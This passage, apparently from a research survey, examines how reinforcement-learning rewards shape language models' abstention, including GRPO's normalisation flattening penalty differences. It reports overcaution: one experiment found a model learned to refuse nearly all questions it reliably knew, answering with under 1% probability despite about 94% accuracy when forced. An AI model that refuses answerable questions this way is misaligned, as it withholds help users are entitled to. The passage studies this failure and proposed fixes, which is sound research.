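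Zhang and colleagues, who trained TruthRL on questions without documents, got much less control from the reward. The only large change in coverage came at the bottom of the range. At $r = -1$, where a refusal gets the same reward as a wrong answer, Qwen 2.5 7B answered nearly everything. At $r = -0.9$, coverage dropped sharply, even though the implied threshold is only 0.05.

He and colleagues offer an explanation for this kind of failure. TruthRL uses GRPO, an algorithm that samples a group of responses to each question, subtracts the group's average reward from each response's reward, and divides the result by the group's standard deviation. In a group of four wrong answers and one refusal, the refusal's adjusted reward is 2 whether it originally earns −0.9 or 0. When a group contains only two kinds of outcome, the division removes the effect of how far apart their rewards are. He and colleagues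 found that groups containing correct answers, wrong answers and refusals were rare.

*Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient* (Che, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) shows that the same calculation can replace the intended threshold with 0.5 when a model rarely answers. In a group with four refusals and one answer, the answer's adjusted reward is 2 if it is right and −2 if it is wrong, whatever the original penalty. Training then favours answering any question the model gets right more than half the time.

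Fixing this makes it possible to train one model that takes its threshold from the prompt, as Idk-HIR did with supervised labels. *Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning* (2025) reports an earlier attempt with GRPO, in which the model's error rate hardly changed with the stated threshold. The refusal rate of Mohamadi and colleagues' single model varied by only 8 points across the penalties, compared with 34 points for their separately trained models. In work by He and colleagues, who removed the division by the standard deviation, a Qwen3 4B model refused about 19% of questions when the target in the prompt was 0.1 and about 49% when it was 0.9, averaged over eight benchmarks. Its accuracy on the questions it answered rose from about 68% to 81%.

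The threshold does control how cautious the model is, but 81% accuracy is well short of the 90% target. By the formula for the average score, a model with 81% accuracy scores below zero at a threshold of 0.9, so on these averages a user who penalizes errors that heavily would do better with no answers at all.

Penalising errors can also make a model stop answering. Che and colleagues trained Qwen 2.5 1.5B on a mixture of easy and hard questions in which answering everything would lose points overall. Within ten training steps, its median probability of answering questions it knew well fell from 1.000 to below 0.01. When forced to answer them, it was still right at least 94% of the time. When the researchers removed the hard questions' influence on the reward, the model kept answering the easy ones, which shows that it had learned from the hard questions to refuse in general.

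Che and colleagues therefore recommend training the model to answer every question and report a confidence, and applying the threshold only when the model is in use. In their single run with a 7B model, this approach ended with 98% coverage and 94% accuracy. They use a small added component to compute the confidence from the model's hidden state, so the threshold is again separate from the text of the answer.
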